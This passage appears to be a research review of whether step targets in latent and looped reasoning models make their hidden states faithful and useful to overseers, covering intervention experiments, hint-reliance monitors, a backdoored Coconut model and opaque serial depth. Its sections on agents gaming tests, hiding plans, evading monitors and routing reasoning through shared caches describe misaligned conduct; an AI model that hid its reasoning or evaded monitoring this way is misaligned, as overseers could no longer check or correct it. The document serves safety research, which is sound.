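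A vague state would also produce varied continuations, so part of that difference may be noise. The majority answer was no more accurate after a latent step (44.2% against 44.1%). But step targets don't seem to remove the variety. When Cui and colleagues sampled only the final answer, GPT-2 gave 13.0 different answers per problem with CODI and 13.6 with SIM-CoT's step targets added.

### Does the model need its latent steps?

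A latent step can't explain an answer that the model would have given without it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether answers depended on the latent steps in Coconut and CODI, with GPT-2 and Llama 1B as the base models. Neither method has step targets or a loop, and each model produced six latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five tokens and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six.

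On two tests of logical deduction, ProntoQA and the similar ProsQA, the latent reasoning models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach the same answer, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of that reasoning. On GSM8K, every latent reasoning model needed at least some of its latent tokens.

They also trained models that could answer directly, through latent tokens, or through written steps, so all three modes had the same training. For Coconut, the latent tokens did not improve results on the logic tests. For CODI, the latent and direct modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On GSM8K, the latent mode ranged from 5.9 points better than direct answers to 2.4 points worse. Much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning on these tests therefore came from training on the traces, and the extra computation at test time contributed little.

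Cui and colleagues asked whether stronger supervision changes this. They compared Coconut and CODI, which they class as weakly supervised, with two methods that give the latent states more specific targets. These were SIM-CoT, added to CODI, and CoLaR, which trains each latent state to match the average of the vectors for a group of tokens in the gold trace. Just before the answer, they added random noise to the latent token's embedding. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last token of a written chain of thought. The table gives accuracy for Llama 1B.

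| Method | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, no noise | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT step targets | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written chain of thought | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

CODI kept about half of its GSM8K accuracy under noise, while the version with step targets kept 18%. This is the most direct evidence that step targets make a model less likely to bypass its latent states. But the effect was small on GPT-2, where CODI fell from 43.6% to 8.9% and SIM-CoT from 42.2% to 7.1%. On ProsQA, step targets made hardly any difference, and a model that scores 97.6% with a corrupted latent state clearly has another way to find the answer.

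The noise test is also crude. The noise was about 100 times as large as the original embedding, so it could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to losing the step. This seems to have happened with the written baseline, whose accuracy fell to 0.03%, even though the same Llama model scores about 29% when fine-tuned to answer directly. Some of SIM-CoT's larger drop could therefore come from sensitivity to the noise itself.

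Cui and colleagues describe a trade-off: stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves less room for alternative solutions. CoLaR fits this on GPT-2, where it gave only 3.2 different answers per problem. On Llama 1B it gave 7.6, slightly more than CODI's 6.4, so whether stronger supervision limits alternative solutions seems to depend on the method and the model.

### Traces behind right and wrong answers

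After finding that GSM8K models use their latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in those tokens. Their first method starts from a gold trace and takes the ten most probable tokens at each latent position. It then works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers in each step appear earlier than the result they produce. It can also accept numbers from the question.

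| Trace searched for | Found when the model was right | Found when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any known valid solution | 65–93% | 24–36% |

The ranges cover the four combinations of method and base model. A control search for five solutions borrowed from other problems found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. But for three of the four models, the 65–71% success rate depended on taking numbers from the question. Without those numbers, it fell to 8–17%, because the latent tokens held results such as 30 but not the 10 and 3 that produced them.

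The comparison between right and wrong answers is also biased. For a wrong answer, the search first looks for the correct answer among the ten most probable tokens at the answer position, and it was there only 46.5% to 56.0% of the time. So for about half of the wrong answers, the search failed before it reached a latent token.

The second method, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace. In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. If a latent token decodes to 30, the method lists calculations that could give 30 from the available numbers, including 10×3, and tests each candidate by changing the question. For example, if Carmen takes 12 minutes per crossword instead, a token that holds 10×3 should decode to 36. The method runs three such tests on each candidate step, then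 links the verified steps backwards from the final answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for full reasoning traces on 460 problems in which every number was distinct and fitted into one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a full trace behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Coconut was much less readable on Llama 1B, where the rate of verified traces was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

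The lower rate for wrong answers matters because an overseer most needs to see the reasoning when it has gone wrong. A missing trace can be a warning, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip steps in these cases and miscalculate as a result. But a missing trace doesn't show where the mistake is, and correct answers can lack one too. Under the strictest version of the test, a third of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 had no verified trace. The gold trace can also be present when the answer is wrong, as it was in at least 24% of cases, usually alongside a wrong trace with higher probability. An overseer who found only the gold trace would see correct reasoning even though the model's answer was wrong.

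Step targets might narrow this difference, but Fan and colleagues average LOTUS's readout scores over all 1,319 test questions and don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational. Changing 10 minutes to 12 changes the question, which can change everything the model computes from it. The latent token would move from 30 to 36 and the answer from 70 to 76 even if the model calculated the answer without using the token. To find out whether the token affects the answer, an experimenter has to change the token while keeping the question the same.

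### What happens when researchers change the states

The simplest change is to swap latent tokens between questions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with Coconut on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Only 7.8% to 23.1% of the answers changed, and accuracy barely changed. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% to 74.9% of the answers. The test put Coconut at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues had trained the models on ProntoQA, and many MMLU questions depend more on recalling a fact than on reasoning through several steps.

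In arithmetic, latent tokens have more effect. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed them from GPT-2 models at test time:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | With latent tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed learned tokens in place of latent ones | 26.4% | 21.4% |

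The last model, a control, was trained with Coconut's curriculum, but its thought tokens were the same for every question and it never fed a hidden state back as input. Its hidden states at those tokens still decoded to correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI's did. When Aswal and colleagues removed the tokens, however, it lost less accuracy than CODI.

Removing latent tokens can be a misleading test on its own, because latent states can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't need them. The model in the second row did better without its latent tokens, but when Aswal and colleagues gave it a different question and inserted the latent states from the original one, its output moved back towards the original answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also found that transplanting a whole latent sequence moved the answer towards the donor problem's answer,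 more reliably than transplanting written reasoning did.

These transplants move everything in the state, whether or not it can be read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, came closer to isolating a single step by training a small CODI model on problems with one intermediate value. Each problem requires multiplying two inputs and adding 1, then multiplying the result by a third input and adding 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. They could decode the intermediate value at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 36% and 71%.

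Liang and Pan then changed the second input so that the model answered incorrectly, and restored the correct hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker just before the latent tokens recovered up to 100% of the answers. Restoring it at the first latent token recovered around 80%, at the second around 70%, and at the later ones none. The value was still readable in the last latent token, although changing it there made no difference to the answer.

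The third and fourth latent tokens still hold usable copies of the value. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer's access to all the latent tokens and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, and reopening any one of the first four latent tokens restored most of it. Correcting one copy probably fails because the wrong value still reaches the answer from earlier positions. An overseer who reads one position can't tell which copy the model will use.

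Looped models have produced the most encouraging result. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examines a model that follows a chain of ten relations between entities. At the start of a loop, the experimenters found the last entity they could decode with confidence and replaced only the part of the state that encoded it. If the model used that entity, the next ones in the chain should change to match. In 81.3% to 97.9% of cases, the one or two entities that followed from the replacement became the top-ranked readout. The edits also steered the final answer, so the readable entity was part of the computation, at least in this model.

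However, a loop can undo an edit. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes experiments that replace one concept with another partway through a calculation.

 

When *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied its edit only to the second loop, later loops recomputed the original content from the question and partly restored the original answer. Maintaining the edit in every loop prevented this. In the successful cases, the original answer fell from first place to a median rank of 294 by the fourth loop.

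### Changing a 6 to a 7

A looped model with step targets should pass a similar test. RELAY's example, 3×2+6÷3, suits the test well because RELAY receives the question only once. After iteration 1, the states should decode to "6+6÷3=". The experimenter edits only the state at the first 6, until it decodes to 7, and then runs the last two iterations. If the model computes with what the readout shows, iteration 2 should decode to "7+2=" and the answer should change from 8 to 9.

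The edit should be as small as possible. The output layer scores each token by multiplying the state h by that token's row of weights, w. Adding a multiple of the difference between two rows,

h′ = h + α(w₇ − w₆)

raises the score of 7 relative to 6 by α‖w₇ − w₆‖². The experimenter increases α until 7 ranks first, checking the actual readout because many models rescale the state before the output layer. A second run replaces the whole state at that position with one from a donor problem, such as 7×1+6÷3, whose first round is "7+6÷3=".

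| Answer after the small edit | Answer after the whole-state swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | The model uses the readable part of the state |
| 8 | 9 | The model uses something else in the same state |
| 8 | 8 | The model gets the value from another position |
| Neither 8 nor 9 | Any | The small edit disrupted the computation |

The last row uses the standard for state swaps from *Beyond the Training Horizon*, that an edit must produce the matching alternative computation and not just make the model worse. Random edits of the same size would show how often the answer changes by chance. The test should also include problems the model originally got wrong, because decoding was weakest on those in Coconut and CODI.

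A model could pass while also using hidden content. The reverse experiment checks for this by keeping the readable part of the state fixed and replacing the rest with material from other problems. If the answer often changes while the readout stays the same, the readout omits something the model uses.

LOTUS is harder to test because it attends to the stored question at every iteration. If an experimenter changed block 1 of LOTUS-aux after iteration 1, the next iteration could calculate the original 6 again. Holding the edit in place would prevent this, but if the model follows the edit only when it is held, the model has a second source for the value. In post-loop LOTUS, editing block 1 after the loop would not affect block 2, which already contains its own result. The experimenter would have to edit the last step, or intervene before the final iteration, when the states have no targets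 of their own.

### Making the readout the only way forward

A developer could try to guarantee faithfulness through the design. After each iteration, the model would choose a token at every position, discard the hidden states, and begin the next iteration from the embeddings of those tokens. Cui and colleagues use the same contrast to distinguish latent reasoning from ordinary text generation. In simplified form, the input to the next step is

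latent reasoning: e_{t+1} = h_t

written reasoning: e_{t+1} = E(x_t), where x_t is the token chosen from softmax(W h_t)

E(x) is the embedding of token x. With the second rule, about 17 bits per position pass from one iteration to the next, and all of them are readable. Changing a 6 to a 7 would change everything the model computes from that token.

But a model that writes intermediate tokens and continues from them is producing a chain of thought. It would differ from an ordinary model only in that it could write a whole step in one pass instead of one token at a time. That might keep some of the speed advantage, but the model would lose the flexibility that made hidden states attractive, because it could no longer carry forward a half-finished result or several candidate solutions. Choosing each position's token separately would also bring back combinations such as "3÷", which LOTUS can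 tolerate because it never has to continue from them.

Training would also be harder, because picking a single token blocks the gradient from the answer loss to earlier iterations. A developer could keep the gradient by passing on an average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability. But small differences in probability among thousands of unlikely tokens would then carry information forward again, and someone who read only the top token would miss it.

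Even the strict version blocks only one way of bypassing the written step. If the question is still in the model's input, the model can recalculate the value without using the step. Hidden information can also pass through stored attention vectors if the model keeps them from earlier iterations. Both are possible in ordinary written reasoning, so forcing the steps into text doesn't by itself make them faithful.

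## Would step targets help an overseer notice misbehaviour?

Step targets would probably help an overseer much more with catching wrong arithmetic than with catching misbehaviour. The closest available experiment used a model with step labels but no loop. The decoder that came with the labels barely helped a monitor tell whether the model had taken its answer from a hint. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a looped model.

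### Checking the work and checking the motive

In one GSM8K problem, John writes 20 pages a day, and the task is to find how many days he needs to write three 400-page books. Suppose a model's hidden states decode to "3×400=1200" and "1200÷20=60", and it answers 60. An overseer can confirm in seconds that both equations are correct. But if the user had mentioned in the prompt that the answer is 60, the model might have copied it, and the same two equations could still appear. Checking them wouldn't show whether the model calculated its answer or copied it.

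A leaked answer is the easy case because the overseer can see it in the prompt. A coding agent's decoded steps could be "find the failing function", "change the comparison" and "run the tests" even if the agent were trying to pass the tests by any means instead of fixing the bug. An assistant that planned to hide something from its user later might have no reason to mention the plan while solving the current problem.

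Step labels come from demonstrations of honest work. A gold trace for John's problem contains two equations and no step like "use the number the user mentioned". The output layer's vocabulary includes the words for such a step, but no training example trains a hidden state to decode to it.

The labels could even do harm if a developer keeps the step loss on for problems that leak the answer. The loss would reward the model for states that decode to the honest solution, whether or not its answer depended on that solution. The model could learn to produce those steps while copying the leaked answer.

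### When the steps and the answer disagree

A readout could still be useful if it doesn't show the hint. A model that copies its answer from the hint may work through the problem incorrectly, so that its steps lead to 80 but its answer is 60. The overseer wouldn't know why the two differ, but would have a reason to review the run.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much of this signal remains when a model reasons in hidden states. They compared four versions of Llama 1B: one that answered directly, one that wrote out its steps, CODI, and CODI with SIM-CoT's step targets. The tasks were GSM8K and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. They ran the model on each question with and without a hint, a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. A run counted as relying on the hint if the model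 gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

The original models were poorly suited to this test. The hint lowered SIM-CoT's GSM8K accuracy from 56.1% to 29.5%, so it seems to have confused the model more than it helped. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every version on a mix of problems with and without hints. Afterwards SIM-CoT scored 54.5% without a hint and 93.4% with one. The decoder loss stayed at full weight during this training, so SIM-CoT learned to exploit hints while its latent tokens still had step targets.

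In mathematics, the version with written reasoning often showed signs of relying on the hint. In one run it wrote "20−4=16" and "16/20*100=80", then answered 60. Its answer contradicted its last computed step in 79% of the runs that relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On ECQA, the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26% of the runs that relied on the hint and 7% of the others. Common-sense questions allow many lines of argument, and the model could often write a plausible one for the hinted answer.

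This signal depends on the model being unable to solve the problem. A run counts as hint reliance only if the model gives a different answer without the hint. Since the hint is correct, that answer is wrong, so these are problems on which the model's own steps tend to be wrong. If a more capable model could produce a correct solution but copied the answer anyway, its steps would not contradict its answer, and this definition wouldn't count the run as hint reliance.

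Even a good signal would create a lot of work for an overseer if misbehaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs relied on a hint, a monitor with the mathematics rates would flag 79 of them and 396 of the other 9,900, so about one flag in six would be correct. With the ECQA rates, it would flag 26 of the 100 and 693 of the others. A monitor based on hidden-state readouts would probably raise more false alarms, because those readouts are noisier than written text and can lack a full trace even when the answer is correct.

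### What the step labels added

Ferreira and colleagues scored each monitor by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A monitor gives each run a suspicion score, Z. Pick one run that relied on the hint and one that didn't, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives the first a higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(Z_relied > Z_other) + ½ P(Z_relied = Z_other)

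Suppose three runs relied on the hint and scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while three others did not and scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If each run in the first group is paired with each run in the second, the first group's run has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Given the mismatch rates, a rule that flagged every contradiction in the mathematics runs and nothing else would score (0.79 + 0.96)/2, or about 0.88. A general-purpose language model that read the written reasoning and judged whether the hint had steered it also averaged about 0.88. The contradictions could therefore account for nearly all of the language model's success.

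The table gives averages for language models that Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned to detect hint reliance. These monitors always saw the question, including the hint. The figures are calculated from the scores on two other datasets and the reported change from the original datasets, so they could be off by 0.01.

| Model under test | What the monitor read besides the question | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
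| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| CODI | Answer and output-layer readout | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and output-layer readout | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoder readout | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Written chain of thought | Answer and written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.68 |

Reading the decoder's output raised the monitor's GSM8K score on SIM-CoT by only 0.02. The plain output-layer readout did better, but it worked equally well on CODI, which has no step targets. On ECQA, neither readout made a clear difference, and the decoder repeated a fragment beginning with "People" whatever the question was.

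Access to the model's internal numbers helped more consistently. Ferreira and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the answer token, and it scored 0.90 or 0.91 on GSM8K for all four versions. On ECQA, scores ranged from 0.78 for SIM-CoT to 0.94 for the version that answered directly. These results fit their conclusion that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. But the probes were less dependable on new material. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the SIM-CoT probe fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

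The answer-only rows are a reason to be careful with all of these scores. A monitor given only the question and the answer scored 0.81 on SIM-CoT, and it may have learned to recognise hard problems. When the hint is correct and the model nearly always follows it, identifying the runs that relied on the hint is nearly the same as identifying the problems the model would have got wrong without it. The probes could also have been detecting difficulty rather than reliance on the hint.

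The study covers one small base model and one kind of hint, and the experimenters deliberately trained the model to use the hints. Ferreira and colleagues also note that they did not test recurrent-depth models.

### Finding the cue instead of its use

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. She then trained linear probes to detect the exploit from the hidden states at every loop depth. Every probe scored an AUROC of 1.0, apparently detecting the exploit perfectly.

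Her controls suggest otherwise. Probes also scored 1.0 on the same model before the reinforcement learning meant to teach it the exploit, and on the input embedding alone, which exists before the loop computes anything. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes could therefore reach a perfect score by detecting the leak itself, even if the model ignored it.

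Fatima concludes that for this exploit and architecture, the loop gave a monitor no information beyond the input, and that every study of this kind should include an input baseline. Her model is tiny, and she expects the loop to matter for some other kinds of exploit. But the baseline takes little work, and some encouraging results look weaker because they lack one.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut model based on GPT-2 so that a marker in the prompt triggered reasoning towards an immoral choice, while the output stayed acceptable more than 90% of the time. A second marker released the harmful output. Ramjee trained probes on cases where the outputs differed and tested them on cases where they didn't. The probes separated the two kinds of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.951 at the first latent token and 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee interprets the decline as a plan that the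 model forms early and then suppresses. But the first marker was present in every positive example and absent from every negative one, in both training and testing. A probe that had learned only to detect the marker would transfer just as well, and its score would fall if traces of the marker faded over the six tokens. The main experiments don't include a probe on the input alone.

Controls can also strengthen a result. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained probes to recover intermediate results from a looped model that follows a chain of links. The same probes were within 0.008 of chance on an untrained copy of the model, so the signal had come from what the model learned. The model has to compute these intermediate results, whereas a leak is in the input from the start. Step targets make the computed results easier to read.

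### Labels for the misbehaviour itself

A developer could try to close the gap by writing labels for dishonest runs too. If the experimenters know that a model copied a hint, the label for that run could be "took 60 from the user's message". Ferreira and colleagues suggest a related design that reserves some latent positions for supervision aimed at monitoring.

True labels are hard to get because the experimenters have to find out separately, for each training run, whether the model used the hint. Labelling every prompt that contains a hint would teach the model to report the hint's presence rather than its use, which is the mistake Fatima's controls exposed. Labels for hints also might not carry over to behaviour that nobody had thought to label, such as exploiting a faulty test. And if later training rewarded the model for avoiding detection, it might learn to keep evidence of misbehaviour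 out of the reserved positions.

A separate classifier needs the same labels but doesn't change the model's training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes small classifiers trained to recognise reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. In ordinary language models, signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before the output. This evidence comes from one benchmark and a few model families. A laboratory could use this kind of monitor on a looped model without making any of its iterations decode to a step.

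### The missing hidden-cue experiment

The direct test would be to give a looped model with step targets a hidden cue that it can use, and check whether its readouts reveal that it used the cue. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this. SIM-CoT has step targets but no loop. Wang and colleagues gave looped models a cue, but their monitor read the written reasoning.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) inspected eight looped models iteration by iteration, using some prompts that stated the answer outright. In the smaller Ouro model, attention from the end of the prompt to the stated answer rose 16-fold within two iterations, to about twice what it would be if attention were spread evenly. In two of the other models, it stayed at the even level throughout. Attention doesn't establish that the stated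 answer changed the output. None of the eight models had step targets, so the study doesn't directly test whether they would help an overseer.

LOTUS would be a suitable model to test. The experimenters could add an order number to every problem and continue training on problems where that number equals the answer. John's problem, for example, would end with "order number 60". The model might learn to copy the number, and the prompt would not label it as a hint.

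To find out whether the model used the order number on a given problem, the experimenters would run the problem again with "order number 75". If the answer changed to 75, the model was copying. The monitor would see only the original run, where every prompt contains an order number that matches the answer, so the number's presence would not reveal copying. The experimenters could also restrict the test to problems that the model solves when the number is irrelevant, so that recognising hard problems would help the monitor much less.

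Four monitors would then make the comparison informative:

- one that reads only the question and the answer
- one that also reads the decoded steps
- one that reads the same kind of readout from a LOTUS model trained without step targets
- a probe trained on the hidden states to detect copying

Step targets would have helped if the second monitor clearly beat the first and also beat the third. If only the probe did well, the states would contain evidence of copying that was missing from the decoded steps. The experimenters should run the cue training both with and without the step loss, because the loss might itself keep the readout looking faithful.

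Per-iteration targets might have one advantage over post-loop ones, because they set when each step should become readable. In LOTUS-aux, block 1 has to decode to "3×400=1200" after the first iteration. If 60 were already readable in another block at that point, before the model had any obvious way to calculate it, an overseer could suspect copying. But looped models often reach their final output early for reasons unrelated to copying. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, between 76% and 89% of generated tokens had reached their final form after one iteration. Those models choose one token at a time and most tokens are easy, so the rate for whole answers in LOTUS could be much lower. The experimenters would have to measure that rate on problems without a usable cue before an early 60 could count as evidence of copying.

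## How do step targets compare with reasoning in visible tokens?

Reasoning in visible tokens is slower than running a loop with step targets, but it lets an overseer read intermediate results that the calculation depends on, because an ordinary transformer can't continue a long calculation without passing them through text. A step target gives the overseer a readable copy of a result, while the calculation continues in hidden states that may hold much more.

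### Why a long calculation has to leave a written record

Suppose an ordinary transformer has 24 layers and uses two of them for each step of a calculation, so it can do 12 steps in one pass. If a problem needs 100 steps, each depending on the one before, the model needs at least nine passes, with at least eight tokens between them to carry results forward. The model can't finish without producing those tokens, though an overseer who reads them doesn't see every step.

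*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of sequential computation it can perform without passing through readable tokens. The paper counts basic operations because what counts as a layer varies between designs. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to a single number. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add two pairs and one to add the two sums.

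Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

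The 9 is an upper limit, because another arrangement of operations might compute the same function in fewer rounds. For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits from 4,490 for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model, each at the longest text the model accepts. The limit for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises it by only eight operations.

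Looping raises the figure much faster. Redwood Research gives an approximation for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

D is the number of values in a hidden state, and the brackets mean rounding up. Running the whole stack k times between tokens multiplies the result by k. If a 24-layer model, such as the smaller Ouro, has 2,048 values per hidden state and processes a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer adds 44 + 12 + 17 = 73 to the depth. The total is 1,752 for one pass, 7,008 for four and 14,016 for eight. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A per-token loop with a few iterations can therefore stay within the range of existing models, although Redwood Research points out that even doubling the depth equals years of growth in ordinary models.

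The latent-block layout increases the depth in a different way, by removing the visible reasoning tokens. On short GSM8K solutions, written reasoning takes about 28 passes, each ending in a readable token. LOTUS makes at least seven sequential passes, six for the loop and one to start the answer, and only the last has to produce text. LOTUS is faster because it does much less sequential work, but its longest unreadable stretch is about seven times as long.

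Opaque serial depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, which may be far more than it uses. It also doesn't count parallel work, so a fairly shallow model that uses something like the doubling method can still do a lot of hidden reasoning.

### Do decoded steps count as readable?

Per-iteration targets appear to solve the problem of long hidden stretches of computation. If every iteration of LOTUS-aux counted as a readable stop, its longest hidden stretch would shrink to about one pass. This solution works only if a hidden state that decodes to "6÷3=2" should count as readable.

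Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever does the counting, and suggest two ways to make it. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only that point in the computation. Supervised states do fairly well on questions such as "what did the model multiply?", but they did badly on "did the model copy the answer from a hint?" in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, where the decoder's text barely helped the monitor.

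Another way to compare latent states with visible tokens is to ask what training optimises them to do. A step loss trains a state to decode to text written by people, which counts in favour of step targets. However, the answer loss trains the same state to be useful to later computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard competing incentives like this as a reason for less confidence. Reinforcement learning puts a similar pressure on written reasoning, but a hidden state can carry much more information besides the text it decodes to, because it passes on thousands of numbers while a written token passes on only its identity.

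Under Redwood Research's stricter rule, a point in the computation doesn't count as readable if training sends gradients back through it, because the gradients can reshape the state there into whatever helps the next stage, even if it means nothing to a human. In ordinary chain-of-thought training, the choice of a token blocks those gradients. LOTUS sends them back through all of its iterations, so under this rule step targets don't reduce its opaque serial depth, no matter how well its states can be decoded.

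The design that carries only tokens from one iteration to the next could qualify if the tokens kept their meaning from pretraining. Text diffusion models revise a whole passage over several rounds, and Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to those that pass only tokens between rounds. It still expects their intermediate text to be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought.

One weakness of the strict rule is that Redwood Research counts ordinary written reasoning as readable even if later training makes it garbled, so that a laboratory can calculate the measure before training begins. A low figure therefore shows that long calculations must pass through tokens, but someone still has to check that the tokens make sense.

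### How a shared cache can remove the limit

Multiplying by the loop count assumes that hidden information from a later iteration at one token can't reach an earlier iteration at the next token. Whether this is true depends on how the model stores its attention vectors.

In the simplest design, which Nanbeige uses, each iteration has its own cache. For example, iteration 3 of the current token reads what iteration 3 of earlier tokens stored. A hidden calculation can therefore move to a later token or a later iteration, but never to an earlier iteration, so the loop count limits its length.

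Separate caches use a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also describe a version for Huginn in which iterations share a limited number of slots. Suppose the model runs ten iterations per token but has only five slots. Iteration 6 then overwrites what iteration 1 stored. When the next token begins, its iteration 1 reads a vector that the previous token produced at iteration 6:

| Token | Reads at iteration 1 | Iterations completed on the longest hidden path by iteration 6 |
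|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from an earlier token | About 5 |
| Second | First token's iteration 6 | About 10 |
| Third | Second token's iteration 6 | About 15 |
| 200th | 199th token's iteration 6 | About 1,000 |

The path gets longer with every token, even though each token gets at most ten iterations. The model still has to write 200 tokens to reach that length, but the calculation doesn't have to pass through their content. In principle, the words could be unrelated filler while the reasoning continued in the cache. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of iterations.

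A model doesn't necessarily use such a path, and it is more likely to learn to if the cache is also shared during training. But if the path exists, a small loop count alone isn't enough to reassure an overseer. The developer would also have to disclose which iterations can read which stored vectors. Step targets wouldn't restore the limit, because they train certain states to be readable without removing any path between them.

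### What latent reasoning saves

Fan and colleagues timed four versions of the Llama 3B model on the GSM8K test set. The table gives the average time per problem in milliseconds, with solutions written as short equations.

| Phase | LOTUS | Written chain of thought | CODI with SIM-CoT | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 16.7 | 15.9 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| Reasoning | 133.0 | 338.8 | 162.7 | 88.2 |
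| Writing the answer | 31.5 | 29.5 | 59.2 | 30.4 |
| Total | 181.2 | 384.2 | 251.4 | 135.1 |

LOTUS reasons 2.5 times faster than the version that writes out its reasoning and finishes 2.1 times faster overall, with accuracy 1.5 points lower. The tested version of SIM-CoT is slower than CODI in every phase because it has extra adapter weights, not because of its step targets.

LOTUS's speed advantage grows when the written solutions are longer. With full sentences, the reasoning phase took 963.6 ms in visible tokens and 140.8 ms in LOTUS, which is 6.9 times faster, and accuracy was effectively tied. If the other two phases took as long as before, the whole response would be about 5.3 times faster. LOTUS barely slows down because the extra positions run in parallel. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues increased the number of latent positions from 6 to 300, and the reasoning phase rose from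 111 ms to 141 ms.

Much of the time saved by replacing written sentences with latent states is also available with visible reasoning. Written equations took 339 ms per problem and written sentences took 964 ms, so training the model to write compactly already gives a 2.8-fold speed-up. The equations were also more accurate in these experiments. Moving from visible equations to latent states saves another 206 ms per problem, and that is the saving to weigh against a loss of oversight.

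These figures also come from one 3B model running one problem at a time on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. This setup favours LOTUS. A processor writing one token at a time for one user spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, while most of its arithmetic units are idle. LOTUS uses those idle units. Its six iterations over 150 positions make 900 position updates, about 32 times as many as the roughly 28 written tokens they replace. A company serving many users at once already fills that idle capacity with other requests, so it would have to pay for the additional arithmetic. Latent reasoning could still respond sooner but cost more per problem. Fan and colleagues don't report timings for larger batches.

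All the LOTUS timings are for post-loop targets. Fan and colleagues say the same saving applies to LOTUS-aux, but they don't time it separately, and reading its steps also requires running the decoder. The decoder reads each block separately, so it could decode all the blocks in parallel, and could do so after the user has the answer. If a monitor had to approve the reasoning before the user saw the answer, the decoding time would reduce the saving. Reading post-loop LOTUS needs only the output layer, so it adds very little time.

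### Where written reasoning fails

The argument from opaque serial depth applies only to reasoning that needs many steps in sequence. Copying an answer from the prompt takes hardly any steps, so even a strict limit on depth would not force a model to mention the copying. This is why written reasoning can be unfaithful even in a model with no loop.

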